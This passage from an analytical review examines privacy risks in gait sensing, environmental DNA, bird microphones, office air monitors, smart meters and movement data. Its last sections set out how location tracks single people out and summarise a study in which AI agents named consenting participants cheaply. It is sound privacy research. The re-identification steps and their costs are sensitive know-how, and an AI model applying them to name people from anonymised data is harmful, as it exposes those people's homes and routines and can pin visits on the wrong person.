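*MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026), the next dataset from the same institute, allows that test. The team recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor at once: video, depth, near-infrared and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, and both kinds of WiFi data. They placed a set of sensors in each of four positions, one at hip height and three above head height, though the WiFi receivers at the two sides were lower. The first session, in November 2024, used the same models of WiFi equipment and the same five ways of walking as the BFId study. The two studies therefore probably share many participants, so the same-visit WiFi results in *MultiGait* aren't an independent confirmation of the 99.5%.

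The researchers invited everyone back in February and March 2025, but only 64 people came, 28 of them twice. Even this much repeat recording is unusual. Of 23 earlier gait datasets that the paper compares, only three include recordings of the same people on more than one occasion, and none of those includes lidar, radar or WiFi data.

Todt, Dissert and colleagues then tested published recognition software on the recordings in two ways. In the same-session test, they trained each system on most of a person's walks from one session and tested it on the rest. In the cross-session test, they trained on every session except the second, which they used for testing. The table gives each sensor's best result from any combination of software and position.

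| Sensor | Same-session accuracy | Cross-session accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100.0% | 73.2% |
| Thermal camera | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| WiFi, channel state information | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| WiFi, beamforming feedback | 99.3% | 1.2% |

Guessing among 199 people would be right 0.5% of the time. Every sensor except radar exceeded 99% accuracy in the same-session test, but none reached 80% in the cross-session test, where the WiFi systems were barely better than guessing. The best radar result there was well above chance, but it was still wrong nine times out of ten, which makes it of little use for finding someone.

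These figures are the highest of many scores, which favours the sensors with more software to choose from. Most combinations of program and position did much worse. Across six programs and four positions, the cross-session accuracy for video ranged from 4.6% to 73.2%. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because for people who came three times, the training data included a later visit as well as an earlier one. Someone trying to recognise a passer-by today has only earlier recordings.

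Todt, Dissert and colleagues also recorded in a laboratory, with constant lighting and one walker at a time, and asked participants to avoid loose clothing and heels. The participants' average age was 23, and all could walk without aid. The researchers point out that such similar people are harder to tell apart, so the figures may understate the risk for a more varied population. Someone with a limp or a walking frame, for example, might be much easier to recognise.

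### What changes between visits

The two tests differ in which clues can help a model recognise someone. Within one visit, a person's training and test walks are minutes apart, so their clothes and shoes are the same, their pace is probably similar, and the room and antennas have not changed. A model that learned any of these clues would score as well as one that learned the person's gait. On a second visit these clues are missing or misleading, and only traits that the person still has can help.

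The 99.5% accuracy therefore applies only to identifying which of 161 people is walking past when all of them were recorded from the same position within the past hour. For recognition on another day, the best MultiGait result from beamforming feedback is 1.2%. The militia that waits near a café for protesters would need to recognise people on another day. Current systems could not do this with WiFi, though they might with lidar if the group of suspects were small and the militia accepted one wrong match in five.

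The only other recent test on different days is much smaller. Xu and colleagues recorded six people in a meeting room on several days of one week, in whatever they were wearing. They used WiFi together with a simple form of sonar, in which a loudspeaker plays a steady, very high tone and microphones pick up the echoes. A model trained on earlier recordings from the room kept what they call "a reasonable level of recognition accuracy" with no new training, but sound did substantially better than WiFi. They attribute the difference to clothing, because fabrics absorb and scatter radio waves differently. With so few people, the result supports only the ranking of the two sensors, though it suggests that a change of clothes is enough to hurt WiFi recognition, even in the same room and week.

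A change of route can also reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues recorded 19 people walking in a home. When they split the walks at random between training and testing, several models identified people almost perfectly. A model tested on a path it had not trained on scored 38.9% from WiFi, 64.0% from sound and 68.8% from both, compared with about 5% for guessing. The model had at least partly confused how people walk with where they walked.

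Accuracy drops even further when the model is tested in a room it wasn't trained in. For ten people who took part in all three of the group's settings, it fell to near chance. Bhatia and colleagues found much the same with a different dataset, in which up to five of six known people were in a room together. A recording counted as correct only if the model correctly identified which of the six were present. Models trained in two rooms got 14% to 28% of recordings right in a third.

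Both groups found that a small amount of data from the new room improved results considerably. When Bhatia and colleagues added 15 labelled recordings from the new room to the training data, accuracy rose to between 31% and 36%. With 376 recordings, it reached 82% to 93%. Xu and colleagues saw a sharp improvement after retraining on 2% of the recordings from the new room. But the added recordings may well come from the same visit as the test recordings. If so, part of the recovery is the same-session effect again, and the results show that a model can adapt quickly to a room, but not that it would recognise the same people there a month later.

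Most of these experiments also had only one person in the room. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, a 2026 analysis, tested cheap WiFi sensors with groups of one to ten people and six methods for separating their signals. It concluded that in dense groups the quality of the sensors limited identification more than the choice of method did. Bhatia and colleagues did get about 95% with groups of up to five, but they used better equipment, in rooms that the model had trained in, and had only six possible people to identify, so their tests were much less like a café at lunchtime than those in the 2026 analysis.

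### Weak models or an unstable trait

Todt, Dissert and colleagues offer two explanations for the cross-session results and do not choose between them. The software may be too weak, in which case better models will recognise people across visits from the same data. Or the traits that the sensors record may not be stable enough for any software to do so.

Todt, Dissert and colleagues support the first reading by pointing to a difference in design. Most of the radar and WiFi systems were classifiers, while most of the camera systems compare embeddings. They suspect that the classifiers never separated the person from the session, and they recommend building embedding systems for radar and WiFi. Avola and colleagues have already built one for WiFi, but the comparison did not include it. Poor tuning seems a less likely explanation. Todt, Dissert and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen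 for the same-session test. When they looked for better ones for five combinations of sensor and software, only radar improved, and it stayed below 10%.

Lidar and depth cameras recorded the same people on the same days as the WiFi sensors, and they still identified more than three-quarters of the walks correctly. So the way these people moved, or at least the outline of their bodies as they moved, had not changed beyond recognition between sessions. If WiFi fails, the more likely reason is that a body's effect on a radio signal depends too much on clothing, surroundings and the exact position of the antennas. Better software might learn to allow for these, but nobody has shown that it can.

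Some of what persisted may have been body shape rather than gait. Todt, Dissert and colleagues note that systems sold as gait recognition may rely on body shape to an unknown degree. The distinction makes little difference to a sensor's operator, but it matters to someone who wants to stay unrecognised, because it is easier to change one's walk for a few minutes than one's height or shoulder width.

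Neither study tested the situation that would most favour an attacker, in which a system records the same person on many visits. Todt, Dissert and colleagues had at most two visits per person to train on. A router in a café might record a regular customer on a hundred days, in different weather and different clothes, using the customer's phone to label each recording. A model trained on this data would learn which parts of the signal change from day to day and which belong to the person. This is the most plausible way for WiFi recognition to start working across visits, and it would not need new hardware. An experiment with fifty regular visitors to one building over a few months would do much to settle which reading is right.

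### Sensors promoted as private

Makers and buyers of sensors often treat thermal cameras, depth cameras, lidar and radar as inherently private. Todt, Dissert and colleagues list several who have claimed this, including the camera maker Axis Communications, the infrared-sensor maker Lynred, and Snap4City, a smart-city platform that has described its counting of people with thermal cameras as compliant with European data protection law. They also count nine academic papers that call WiFi sensing privacy-preserving. Mao and colleagues present WiFi recognition as an answer to the privacy problems of cameras, although its purpose is to recognise people.

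The MultiGait results contradict the claim for three of these sensors. Lidar had the highest cross-session accuracy, and depth and thermal cameras came close to lidar or video. In the two central positions, the depth camera often beat the video camera by more than ten percentage points. With GaitBase, a widely used program, the depth camera scored 76.7% at hip height against 58.6% for video. From the left side, video scored higher, at 73.2% against 65.0% for depth.

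Depth cameras probably do well because gait software discards most of a video image, reducing each frame to a silhouette and then comparing silhouettes. Because a depth camera measures distance, the researchers could find the walker by subtracting the empty room. With video, they needed a separate neural network to identify which pixels belonged to a person. Once the software has a silhouette, the type of camera matters much less.

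A depth camera is still less intrusive than a video camera, which also records the face, the colour of the clothes and what the person is carrying. An operator who used all of this would presumably recognise people better than gait software alone. Replacing a video camera with a depth camera or lidar removes those details, but the system can still recognise a returning visitor, and most people would take "private" to mean that it can't.

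Software can also infer facts about people it cannot recognise. From the same recordings, Todt, Dissert and colleagues inferred participants' gender with 92% to 99.7% accuracy for every kind of camera and for lidar, compared with 50% for guessing. Using lidar, they also assigned people to the correct one of five height bands up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A log containing only "tall woman, 7:40" and "tall woman, 17:55" could be enough to pick out one resident of a small building.

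The claim of privacy has some support only for radar and WiFi, neither of which could reliably recognise people on another visit. That protection comes from the limits of current software, not the design of the devices, and it doesn't cover a single visit. Radar reached 83.4% and WiFi passed 99% when the training and test walks came from the same session, so a building that uses either for anonymous counting may still be able to tell that the person at the lift is the one who came through the door ten minutes earlier.

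## Speech, DNA and household routines in environmental data

WiFi and radar systems are poor at recognising walkers on a second visit, probably because clothes and surroundings alter the signal. DNA stays the same for life, and an adult's voice changes slowly. Ecologists and city engineers accidentally collect traces of both, so these traces might seem the most likely way to identify someone from environmental data. Air-quality sensors and electricity meters instead register the effects of what people do indoors.

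### Human DNA in wildlife samples

Ecologists used to search environmental DNA for one marker at a time, a short stretch that shows which species has been present. That method recovers little human DNA. Many now use *shotgun sequencing*, which reads whatever fragments a sample contains, including human ones. Software then compares each fragment with reference genomes to find which species it came from.

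Whitmore, McCauley and colleagues (2023), in *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture raise beneficial applications*, found human DNA in every sample of seawater and beach sand they had collected in Florida to study sea turtles. Some wild seawater held almost as much human DNA as turtle DNA. A blank sample that had travelled with the others contained 13 to 38 times less human DNA, so contamination explains only a small part of the result. In total, the human DNA came from an unknown number of people and amounted to about 1.8 million pairs of fragments. At 300 letters a pair, that is roughly a sixth of the length of one human genome.

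In 2022 the team deliberately looked for human DNA. They found almost none in a mountain tributary of Ireland's Avoca River, above the last houses, and increasing amounts as the river ran through the town of Arklow. They also found it in footprints that four volunteers left on a beach, and in air pumped through a filter in a turtle hospital room where six staff were working as usual. The same test found none in sand from a closed part of an island or in air from a room that had been empty for a day.

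The researchers could read several things from these samples:

- **Sex.** All the turtle samples contained fragments of the human Y chromosome, so at least one male had contributed to each. Turtles have no Y chromosome. The fragments say nothing about how many women contributed.
- **Ancestry.** Mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, falls into lineages that are more common in some populations than others. The lineages in the footprints and the room air fitted the volunteers, and those in the Florida water broadly fitted the local census.
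- **Disease variants.** The team found seven mitochondrial mutations that geneticists associate with conditions including diabetes, heart disease and eye disease. Six came from water and one from air.

The match to the volunteers is limited. The team knew who had been in the room and showed that the lineages were consistent with that group, but did not pick out one volunteer from the others or from a crowd. The lineage they found most often, H2a2a1, is also that of the standard reference sequence, so software may assign a short fragment to it merely because the fragment lacks any distinctive variant. The disease results are also limited, because nobody knows whose mutations were in the water.

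Whitmore and colleagues nevertheless think it likely that researchers could identify individuals. Their best evidence is the length of the DNA fragments. The longest from the air was almost 149,000 letters, although the average across the human samples was about 1,500. A long fragment comes from a single person, so all the variants on it belong to that person, even when the sample mixes DNA from several people. The team also used chemical probes to pull out the protein-coding parts of human DNA, which raised the human share of the DNA sequenced from one water sample to 48%.

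In work published in 2025, the same laboratory sampled the air over Dublin. Whilde's *What's really in the air Dubliners breathe?* reports that a pump ran for a week two floors above the street at Trinity College, and that the researchers repeated the sampling at two rural sites. The city air contained DNA from cats, rats, cannabis and magic mushrooms, and the human ancestry in it was more diverse than in the countryside. PLOS's *Something in the Air* adds that one person can process a sample and analyse every species in it within a day. That speed matters for surveillance, but the human result is again about a population, because a week of city air on one filter mixes DNA from thousands of people and cannot show when any of them passed.

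### Why a mixed sample rarely names a stranger

Police forces usually compare DNA profiles rather than whole genomes. A standard profile records the lengths of certain repeated sequences at around 20 places in the genome. Everyone inherits one length from each parent at each place, and the combination across all the places is extremely rare.

Suppose two strangers contribute equally to a sample, and at one place in the DNA the laboratory finds four lengths: 12, 14, 15 and 17. The first person could have any two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. If the same thing happens at all 20 places, that person has 6²⁰ possible profiles, more than three million billion. Separating the profiles is easier when one person contributed more DNA, because the stronger signals probably belong to that person. When a sample has four or more contributors and some lengths are missing because the DNA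 has degraded, an analyst often cannot reconstruct any one person's profile.

Checking a known person against the mixture is much easier. The analyst calculates a *likelihood ratio*,

LR = Pr(E | the person and some unknown people contributed) / Pr(E | only unknown people contributed),

where E is the DNA evidence and the total number of contributors is the same in both cases. A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times more probable if the person contributed. But the calculation needs that person's profile, and for a stranger the analyst has none.

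In *The invisible witness*, Fantinato, Fonneløp and colleagues (2023) compared DNA from air and dust in their own forensic institute in Oslo with reference profiles from 55 of its 64 employees. The 40 air samples contained a median of 0.1 nanograms of DNA, about as much as 15 cells hold. About 65% of them were mixtures, and 91% of the 144 dust samples indicated at least four contributors. Even so, with a threshold of 100, 12 of the 17 air samples taken just after people had left an office matched at least one of its regular occupants, as did 93 of the 96 dust samples from offices.

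The DNA was less reliable for showing when and where someone had been. Sixteen hours after people had left, only two of eight air samples matched an occupant, while four matched a colleague who did not work in that office. The colleagues' DNA might have come from an earlier visit or drifted in from elsewhere, so finding someone's DNA in a room's air does not prove they were there recently. People also shed very different amounts of DNA, and one employee's was found in seven of the eight dust samples from a laboratory washing room.

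The institute's small database made these matches possible, because false matches grow with the number of people searched, as they do with a face watchlist. For *N* unrelated people and a threshold of *x*, Fantinato and colleagues expect no more than *N*/*x* false matches per sample on average. With a threshold of 100, that is at most about one for every two samples when searching 55 people, and 10,000 per sample when searching a million. Raising the threshold to a million lowers the limit for a million people to one, but it also rejects the weak, partial profiles that air tends to produce.

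A genealogy database could widen the search, since it can lead investigators to an unknown person through a cousin. But a genealogy search needs much more detailed information from one person's genome, which is hard to get from a mixture of people's DNA.

Later studies also support caution. In *Forensic identification using airDNA* (2025), Tıplamaz, Ömeroğlu Ulu and colleagues had up to four volunteers spend an hour in a small room, then filtered its air for half an hour. The standard DNA profiles they recovered were partial and mixed. Mitochondrial DNA worked better, but the likelihood ratios ranged from just above 1 to about 990, and everyone in the same maternal line shares the same sequence. The team suggests using it mainly to rule people out.

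Forensic scientists in Norway and Australia have since run a test closer to a real crime, in which volunteers staged 15-minute burglaries in 22 occupied homes. The researchers collected 391 samples from air, dust and surfaces, according to Xinhua's *Study explores airborne DNA to help solve burglaries* (2026). Plain (2026) reports in *Criminals Beware* that they had "varying degrees of success" in identifying the intruder, and that cleaning up afterwards did not completely hide the intruder. The researchers want tests with longer delays before sampling. They knew whose DNA they were looking for, which the police often would not.

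Studies of cars have given contradictory results. *Catching an offender from thin air is not that easy* (2025) found nothing informative in the air inside cars, although the seats were a good source. *Unlocking Hidden Clues* (2026) instead tested the cars' own air filters, which had been in use for up to two months. About half of the 104 samples held enough human DNA to analyse, and about a fifth of all the samples gave a complete profile. A pump runs for half an hour, but a cabin filter collects for weeks, usually from the same few people, which is probably the most worrying combination for privacy. Whitmore and colleagues likewise consider the wastewater of a small, stable community more sensitive than samples from a busy tourist beach.

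### Speech on environmental microphones

Microphones that record birds can also record conversations. In *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings*, ecologists put matchbox-sized recorders costing under €100 at 30 sites across Gothenburg, Sweden. These recorders can sample sound up to 192,000 times a second. Traditional telephone calls use 8,000 samples a second, which is enough for people to recognise each other's voices easily.

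Distance limits the recording of speech more than the quality of the recorder does. In the open, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels at one metre, so it falls to about 36 at 16 metres, and a busy street of 70 decibels would drown it out. A shout of 90 decibels at one metre would still be 66 at 16 metres. In a quiet park at night, a recorder could pick up normal conversation from several metres away.

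The best-known cases involve gunshot detectors. ShotSpotter, an American company now called SoundThinking, installs microphones on roofs and lampposts that monitor sound continuously and send a short clip to a reviewer when they detect a bang. In Oakland, California, in 2007, its sensors recorded a dying man calling out the nickname of the person who had shot him, and prosecutors used the recording in the murder trial. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2011, the sensors recorded an argument around a fatal shooting, but a judge later excluded the recording under the state's wiretap law. After a privacy audit by the Policing Project at New York University in 2019, the company cut how long its sensors store sound from 72 hours to 30.

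In both cases people were shouting or calling out close to gunfire, as the loudness figures would suggest. In Oakland, the victim's words pointed to a suspect. Neither case involved software recognising a voice. A few clear words can identify someone even when the recording is too poor to compare voices, and speech-to-text software can search thousands of hours of sound for a name.

*Speaker recognition* means telling people apart by their voices. The software compares embeddings, as it does with images. It needs several seconds of reasonably clean speech from one person and a second recording to compare it with. It can name the speaker only if the second recording is already linked to a name, as a voicemail greeting or a social media video would be. Wind, echoes, traffic and people talking over each other raise the error rate. The shooting cases show that street microphones can capture words,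 but not that they can track a voice from one day to the next.

The Gothenburg team completed a data protection assessment, tried to inform the public, and used software to find and exclude files with human voices. They also recorded in short, intermittent clips to avoid capturing complete conversations. Short clips protect the content of speech better than the speaker's identity, because they can still hold enough speech to compare voices.

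Filtering voices out of environmental recordings protects privacy only as far as the filter works. In *Efficient Speech Detection in Environmental Audio Using Acoustic Recognition and Knowledge Distillation*, Priebe, Ghani and Stowell (2024) trained small speech detectors to imitate a larger one, so that they could run on compact devices. They note that ecologists can use such a detector both to protect privacy and to study how people disturb wildlife. A project that keeps the detector's output to study disturbance has a log of when people spoke near each recorder, even if it deletes the speech itself.

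### Activities in office air

Office air monitors measure temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, fine particles, light and loudness, usually to manage ventilation. A preliminary study in *PrivateHub* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these readings together could reveal what people were doing. The researchers put commercial monitors in two office rooms, where five participants each typed, made Zoom calls, wrote on a whiteboard, and stood while having a drink.

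The researchers assumed that an outsider would have the readings but no record of what was happening. They therefore used *self-training*, in which a model assigns provisional labels to unlabelled data and learns from them. Those labels matched the true activities 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four activities. In the paper's main experiments, which also test a method for hiding chosen activities in shared data, a classifier identified Zoom calls from the raw readings with 93% accuracy.

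Loudness probably helped a lot, since a call is noisier than typing. But the study is small, and the readings drift over a day as a room warms up and fills with carbon dioxide. If each participant did each activity in one unbroken block, the model could have learned the conditions of that block instead of the activity, much as a WiFi model can learn to recognize the recording session instead of the person walking.

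Gao and colleagues scored the model only on recognizing activities. Their experiment is evidence that cheap air sensors can reveal that somebody is on a call, but not that they can identify which of the five participants is calling. In an office with one regular user, this limitation hardly matters, because a staff list supplies the name.

### Household routines and electricity

More sensors reveal more about a household. Gao and colleagues also used existing recordings from apartments with sensors for motion, temperature, light, water, cooker burners and doors. Their classifier detected bathing from the raw data with 70% to 78% accuracy and leaving home with 78% to 87%. Guessing at random among the 11 kinds of activity in the data would be right about 9% of the time.

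A smart meter can reveal some of the same routines from one number, the home's total electricity use. At any moment, that total is

P(*t*) = *s*₁(*t*)*p*₁ + *s*₂(*t*)*p*₂ + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)*p*ₙ + background,

where *p* is the power that an appliance draws and *s* is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The engineer George Hart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out in the 1980s how to split the total back into appliances. Their software looks for sudden steps. If the total jumps by 2,000 watts and drops by the same amount three minutes later, the likely cause is a kettle. A fridge produces a small step at regular intervals day and night, and a washing machine a long heating phase followed by bursts from the motor. Newer systems train neural networks on homes where researchers have metered each appliance separately.

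The method works best with readings every second or so. Meters that report every half hour combine the steps into one total. A 2,000-watt kettle running for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 200-watt television running for the half hour, so the reading alone cannot distinguish them. Large loads still stand out. An electric car charging at 7 kilowatts adds 3.5 kilowatt-hours to each half-hour reading, far more than most other appliances.

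Even coarse electricity readings show when a household gets up, goes to bed or leaves for a holiday, because consumption falls to little more than the fridge and devices on standby while people are asleep or away. In 2018, in a case about smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, a US appeals court accepted that readings every 15 minutes reveal what happens inside a home.

Electricity meter readings are linked to a named account holder, but they look the same whoever in the household switched on the kettle. DNA has the opposite limitation, since a sample can contain something unique to one person but comes without a name. If the account holder lives alone, the supplier's records are close to a diary of that person's routine at home, apart from visitors and appliances on timers. In a family of four, a kettle switched on at three in the morning shows only that somebody was awake, and an observer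 would need other information, such as one parent's shift rota, to work out who.

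## Movement patterns that point to one person

A record of where someone was and when can identify them, even if no sensor has registered their face, walk, voice or DNA. For example, a shift rota can show which parent switched on a kettle at three in the morning. Phone companies hold such records for millions of customers, because each phone connects to one mast after another as its owner moves around. Each entry matches thousands of people, but usually only one person matches them all.

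*Uniqueness* is the share of people who can be singled out from a given number of known sightings. To calculate it, researchers take one person's track, draw a few entries at random and search the data for other tracks that contain the same entries. If they find none, those sightings single that person out. They repeat the test for many people.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer knows that a woman was in a certain district between eight and nine on Monday morning. If one person in 100 was there during that hour, about 10,000 people match in a city of one million. If a second sighting also matches one person in 100 and is independent of the first, only about 100 people match both.

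In general, if each sighting fits a share *q* of *N* people and the sightings are independent, the number of other people who fit all *k* sightings is on average

(*N* − 1) × *q*ᵏ,

and the chance that nobody else fits is (1 − *q*ᵏ)ᴺ⁻¹. For the city of one million, this gives:

| Known sightings | Other people who fit, on average | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Almost zero |
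| 2 | 100 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Living in a larger population does little to hide a person. Each sighting divides the number of people who match by 100, so the population has to grow a hundredfold to make up for one more sighting. In a country of 60 million, an average of 0.6 other people match after four sightings and 0.006 after five.

Real sightings are not independent. If someone is seen at one station at 8:00 and at the next at 8:05, everyone else on the train fits both sightings too, so the second adds almost nothing. If half of the 10,000 people who fit Monday's sighting also fit the next one, 5,000 remain, instead of the 100 expected if the sightings were independent. Sightings also overlap for couples who travel together and neighbours who work for the same employer. Routine has a similar effect, because an observer who knows where somebody slept on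 Monday learns little from where they slept on Tuesday.

In *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, Gao, Sun and Cai (2019) used a month of records from number-plate cameras in Guangzhou, China, to measure how easily vehicles can be told apart by their movements. Several consecutive records of one vehicle matched far more other vehicles than the same number of records drawn from the whole month. A single sighting of an out-of-town vehicle ruled out more vehicles than a single sighting of a local one, probably because the motorways into the city carry less traffic than its main roads. But several sightings of an out-of-town vehicle ruled out fewer than several sightings of a local one, because visitors enter and leave by the same few motorways.

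Sightings on quiet roads also reveal more. In Guangzhou, about 6,400 vehicles a day passed each camera on the smallest class of road, compared with 33,800 on the expressways, so a sighting on a small road could match only about a fifth as many vehicles. An observer learns most from sightings that are in quiet places and far apart in time.

### Phone and card records

The best-known measurement comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which used 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records located people only to the nearest hour and phone mast, yet four of these recorded times and places were enough to single out 95% of them.

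The team then blurred the data by using larger areas and longer time slots. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the precision, so making the data ten times coarser lowered it by only about a fifth. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues reported a similar result for payment records in *Unique in the shopping mall*, where four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people in three months of card transactions.

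Critics replied that a few million people is still a small dataset. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymizing data, estimated that four sightings would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on phone records from a million people. The method assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one identical match. From a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two sightings would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%.

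Farzanehfar and colleagues built a statistical model of how people move and used it to estimate that four sightings would single out 93% of 60 million people. They also proved, assuming that people's tracks are independent of one another, that the share of people who can be singled out falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. Extending the measured curve as a straight line therefore gives a lower bound on that share, which at 60 million people is 22% for four sightings and 87% for five.

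The critics were right that population size matters, since uniqueness with two sightings fell from 86% at 200,000 people to 69% at a million. But an observer can make up for a much larger population with one or two more sightings, as in the worked example. The 93% is less certain than the 95% from 2013 because it comes from a model. When the researchers varied the model's assumptions 63 ways for a population of 20 million, uniqueness with four sightings averaged 88% and fell as low as 43%.

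Identifying a person takes fewer sightings when the location data is finer. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, examined a public dataset that records the locations of 100,000 phone users in Japan by small grid square and half hour. One sighting was enough to single out about 13% of people, and two were enough for about 97%.

The publisher of that dataset had tried to protect people by hiding the city and dates it covered. Mishra and colleagues recovered both. They compared crowding across the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched almost perfectly. The pattern of working days and public holidays fitted only one start date, 15 September 2019, which also placed a sharp drop in activity on the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. They did not try to name anyone. All of these studies started with a separate track for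 each person, but researchers can sometimes recover individual paths from published totals too.

### Home and work

Home and work matter more than any other places for identifying a person from their movements. Most people spend their nights at one address and their working hours at another, so anyone with a few weeks of a person's location data can usually work out both. These places also stay the same for years, so an observer doesn't need to know exactly when the person was there.

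Before phone data was widely available, Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used census data on 103 million people in 42 states to calculate how many American workers share the same home and work areas. The data was synthetic; statisticians had generated it to preserve the real pattern of commuting. The count for each worker included that worker.

| Precision of home and work | Median number of people sharing the pair |
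|---|---|
| Census block (a city block, in towns) | 1 |
| Census tract (about 1,500 resident workers) | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

At least half of the workers studied had a unique pair of home and work city blocks. About 24% shared their pair of home and work census tracts with four or fewer others. People who commute out of their own area are easier to single out than those who work near home, and 94% of the workers commuted to a different tract.

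In the Nagoya data, Mishra and colleagues treated each person's most frequent night-time square as home and their most frequent daytime square as work. This pair was unique for about 68% of people. Adding the other place where they spent the most time raised the share to 91%.

### From a unique track to a name

To identify the person behind a unique track, an observer still has to connect it to information from another source, such as a photograph, a social media post or a directory. Golle and Partridge assumed that if a link to a name exists, somebody will find it. That assumption is sensible when deciding whether to publish data, but it overstates how often observers succeed.

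*De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, compared how distinctive people's movements are with how well they can be matched across two sets of records. The researchers obtained a week of phone records for 2.16 million people in Shanghai, and locations that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo. The phone company had replaced the names with codes and supplied the true matches for checking. Five sightings from the phone records singled out more than 75% of people. But when the researchers used the Weibo locations to find the matching phone, the best of seven published methods scored only about 20%.

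More than 37% of the Weibo locations were over two kilometres from the same person's location in the phone records for that hour. Satellite positioning fails indoors, apps reuse old positions to save battery, and a mast shows only roughly where a phone is. Most people had also sent Weibo only about four locations in the week. Wang and colleagues' new methods allowed for mismatches and improved on the best earlier score by more than 17%. Their test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because everyone in the Weibo data was also in the phone data.

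Uniqueness studies take the known sightings from the same data they search, so every detail matches. Their percentages therefore measure the share of people that an observer with perfect information could single out. An observer relying on another source will usually single out far fewer.

Another way to identify the person behind a location track is to find their home and look up who lives there. Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried this on 172 volunteers who recorded their driving for at least two weeks. A simple rule based on each car's last stop at night located half of the homes to within about 60 metres. Krumm then looked up the estimated positions in a free online phone book. The most successful rules identified nine drivers, or about 5%.

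Much of the failure came from the phone book, which listed only a third of the drivers at their own addresses. Even a perfect search would have named about 57 people, and Krumm's search named nine of them. For 11% of the drivers, the phone book gave somebody else's name at the address, possibly a previous resident's. The software that converted coordinates into street addresses was also poor, and 13% of the drivers lived in buildings with several homes, where a car's parking spot doesn't show which flat the driver lives in.

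### AI agents that search for the name

Until recently, a person had to do the work that Krumm's software couldn't, such as checking several directories, comparing employers' staff pages and noticing when two clues conflicted. Large language models can now do much of this work as *agents*, programs that plan a search, run it, read the results and decide what to look for next.

Netflix once published customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers showed that a few known ratings could identify a customer. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching program. So agents can improve the matching as well as save labour, at least for film ratings.

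In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ used AI agents in June 2026 to try to identify 43 people in Switzerland, who had consented, from their movement data. The agents received three weeks of location points for each person, without names, and could use only public web pages and registers.

The system first estimated where the person lived and worked. It then found the addresses and checked what kind of building the home was. Finally, it looked for someone with public links to both places and for independent evidence to confirm the match. At each step it stopped if the evidence was too weak, and no human took part.

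The researchers had already searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be named, two could be traced only to a household, and 16 could not be found. The agents correctly named 18 people, which is 42% of the 43 and 72% of the 25 who could be named. They also gave one wrong name, after matching a person to the wrong address.

Of the seven people the agents could have named but did not, they traced two to the right household, which revealed at least a surname. In two other cases they found the right person but judged the evidence insufficient. The 72% is a rough figure because the group had only 25 people, and a larger test could plausibly give anything from a little over half to about 85%.

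Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. All 43 attempts finished within a day and cost about $96, or a little over $5 per correct name. At that price, someone could name people in bulk without targeting anyone in particular. Someone who bought tracks for 10,000 phones could try to name every owner for about $22,000.

Thees and colleagues' agents named 42% of all participants in their study, while Krumm's software named 5% in his. Among participants who could be named at all, the agents named 72% and Krumm's software about 16%. Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but those figures have different denominators. The agents did much better on either measure, although some of the improvement comes from what the web now contains. Of Thees and colleagues' 43 participants, 33 appeared by name on a company website and 32 had a LinkedIn profile.

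Several features of the test could have made naming easier or harder than it would be in practice:

- **Simulated tracks.** The researchers generated the location points around each person's real home and workplace, imitating the errors in commercial phone data. Real data may be noisier, which would make it harder to find the right house. But real data also shows where people shop, worship and play sport, whereas the other stops in these tracks were invented.
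- **Apartment blocks.** In a detached house, the address leaves only one household to consider. In a large block it leaves dozens, and the system was designed to give up unless other evidence was very strong. About half of the participants lived in buildings with more than one household.
- **Swiss registers.** A public register lists the type of each building and how many homes it contains, and 19 participants appeared in a public residential directory. The agents named people in that directory more easily. Countries with fewer public records would probably give lower figures.
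- **No human comparison.** Nobody measured how many people an investigator would have named, or how long it would have taken. The researchers also ran each case only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

The agents also gave a wrong name to one of the 16 people who could not be named, or about 6%. In a purchased dataset where most people cannot be named, a similar error rate would attach thousands of tracks to the wrong people, who might then have to explain visits they never made.

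### Applying the results to fixed sensors

All of these experiments in identifying people used devices that travelled with them. Each device's location points shared one code and included the place where the person slept or parked at night. A camera or lidar unit at a junction provides neither a shared code nor an overnight location, so the phone results apply to it only if several conditions hold.

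Something must first link the sightings to one person. A fixed network, such as a set of number-plate cameras, can do this if the thing it registers carries a lasting identifier. Gao and colleagues had records from 516 camera sites in Guangzhou, with every plate replaced by a code. Five records singled out about 90% of vehicles, even when each record gave the time only to the nearest half day. They calculated this on a sample of 100,000 vehicles out of 14 million, so the figure for all 14 million must be lower, but they did not measure it. Card terminals are also fixed and read an identifier that stays the same from one purchase to the next.

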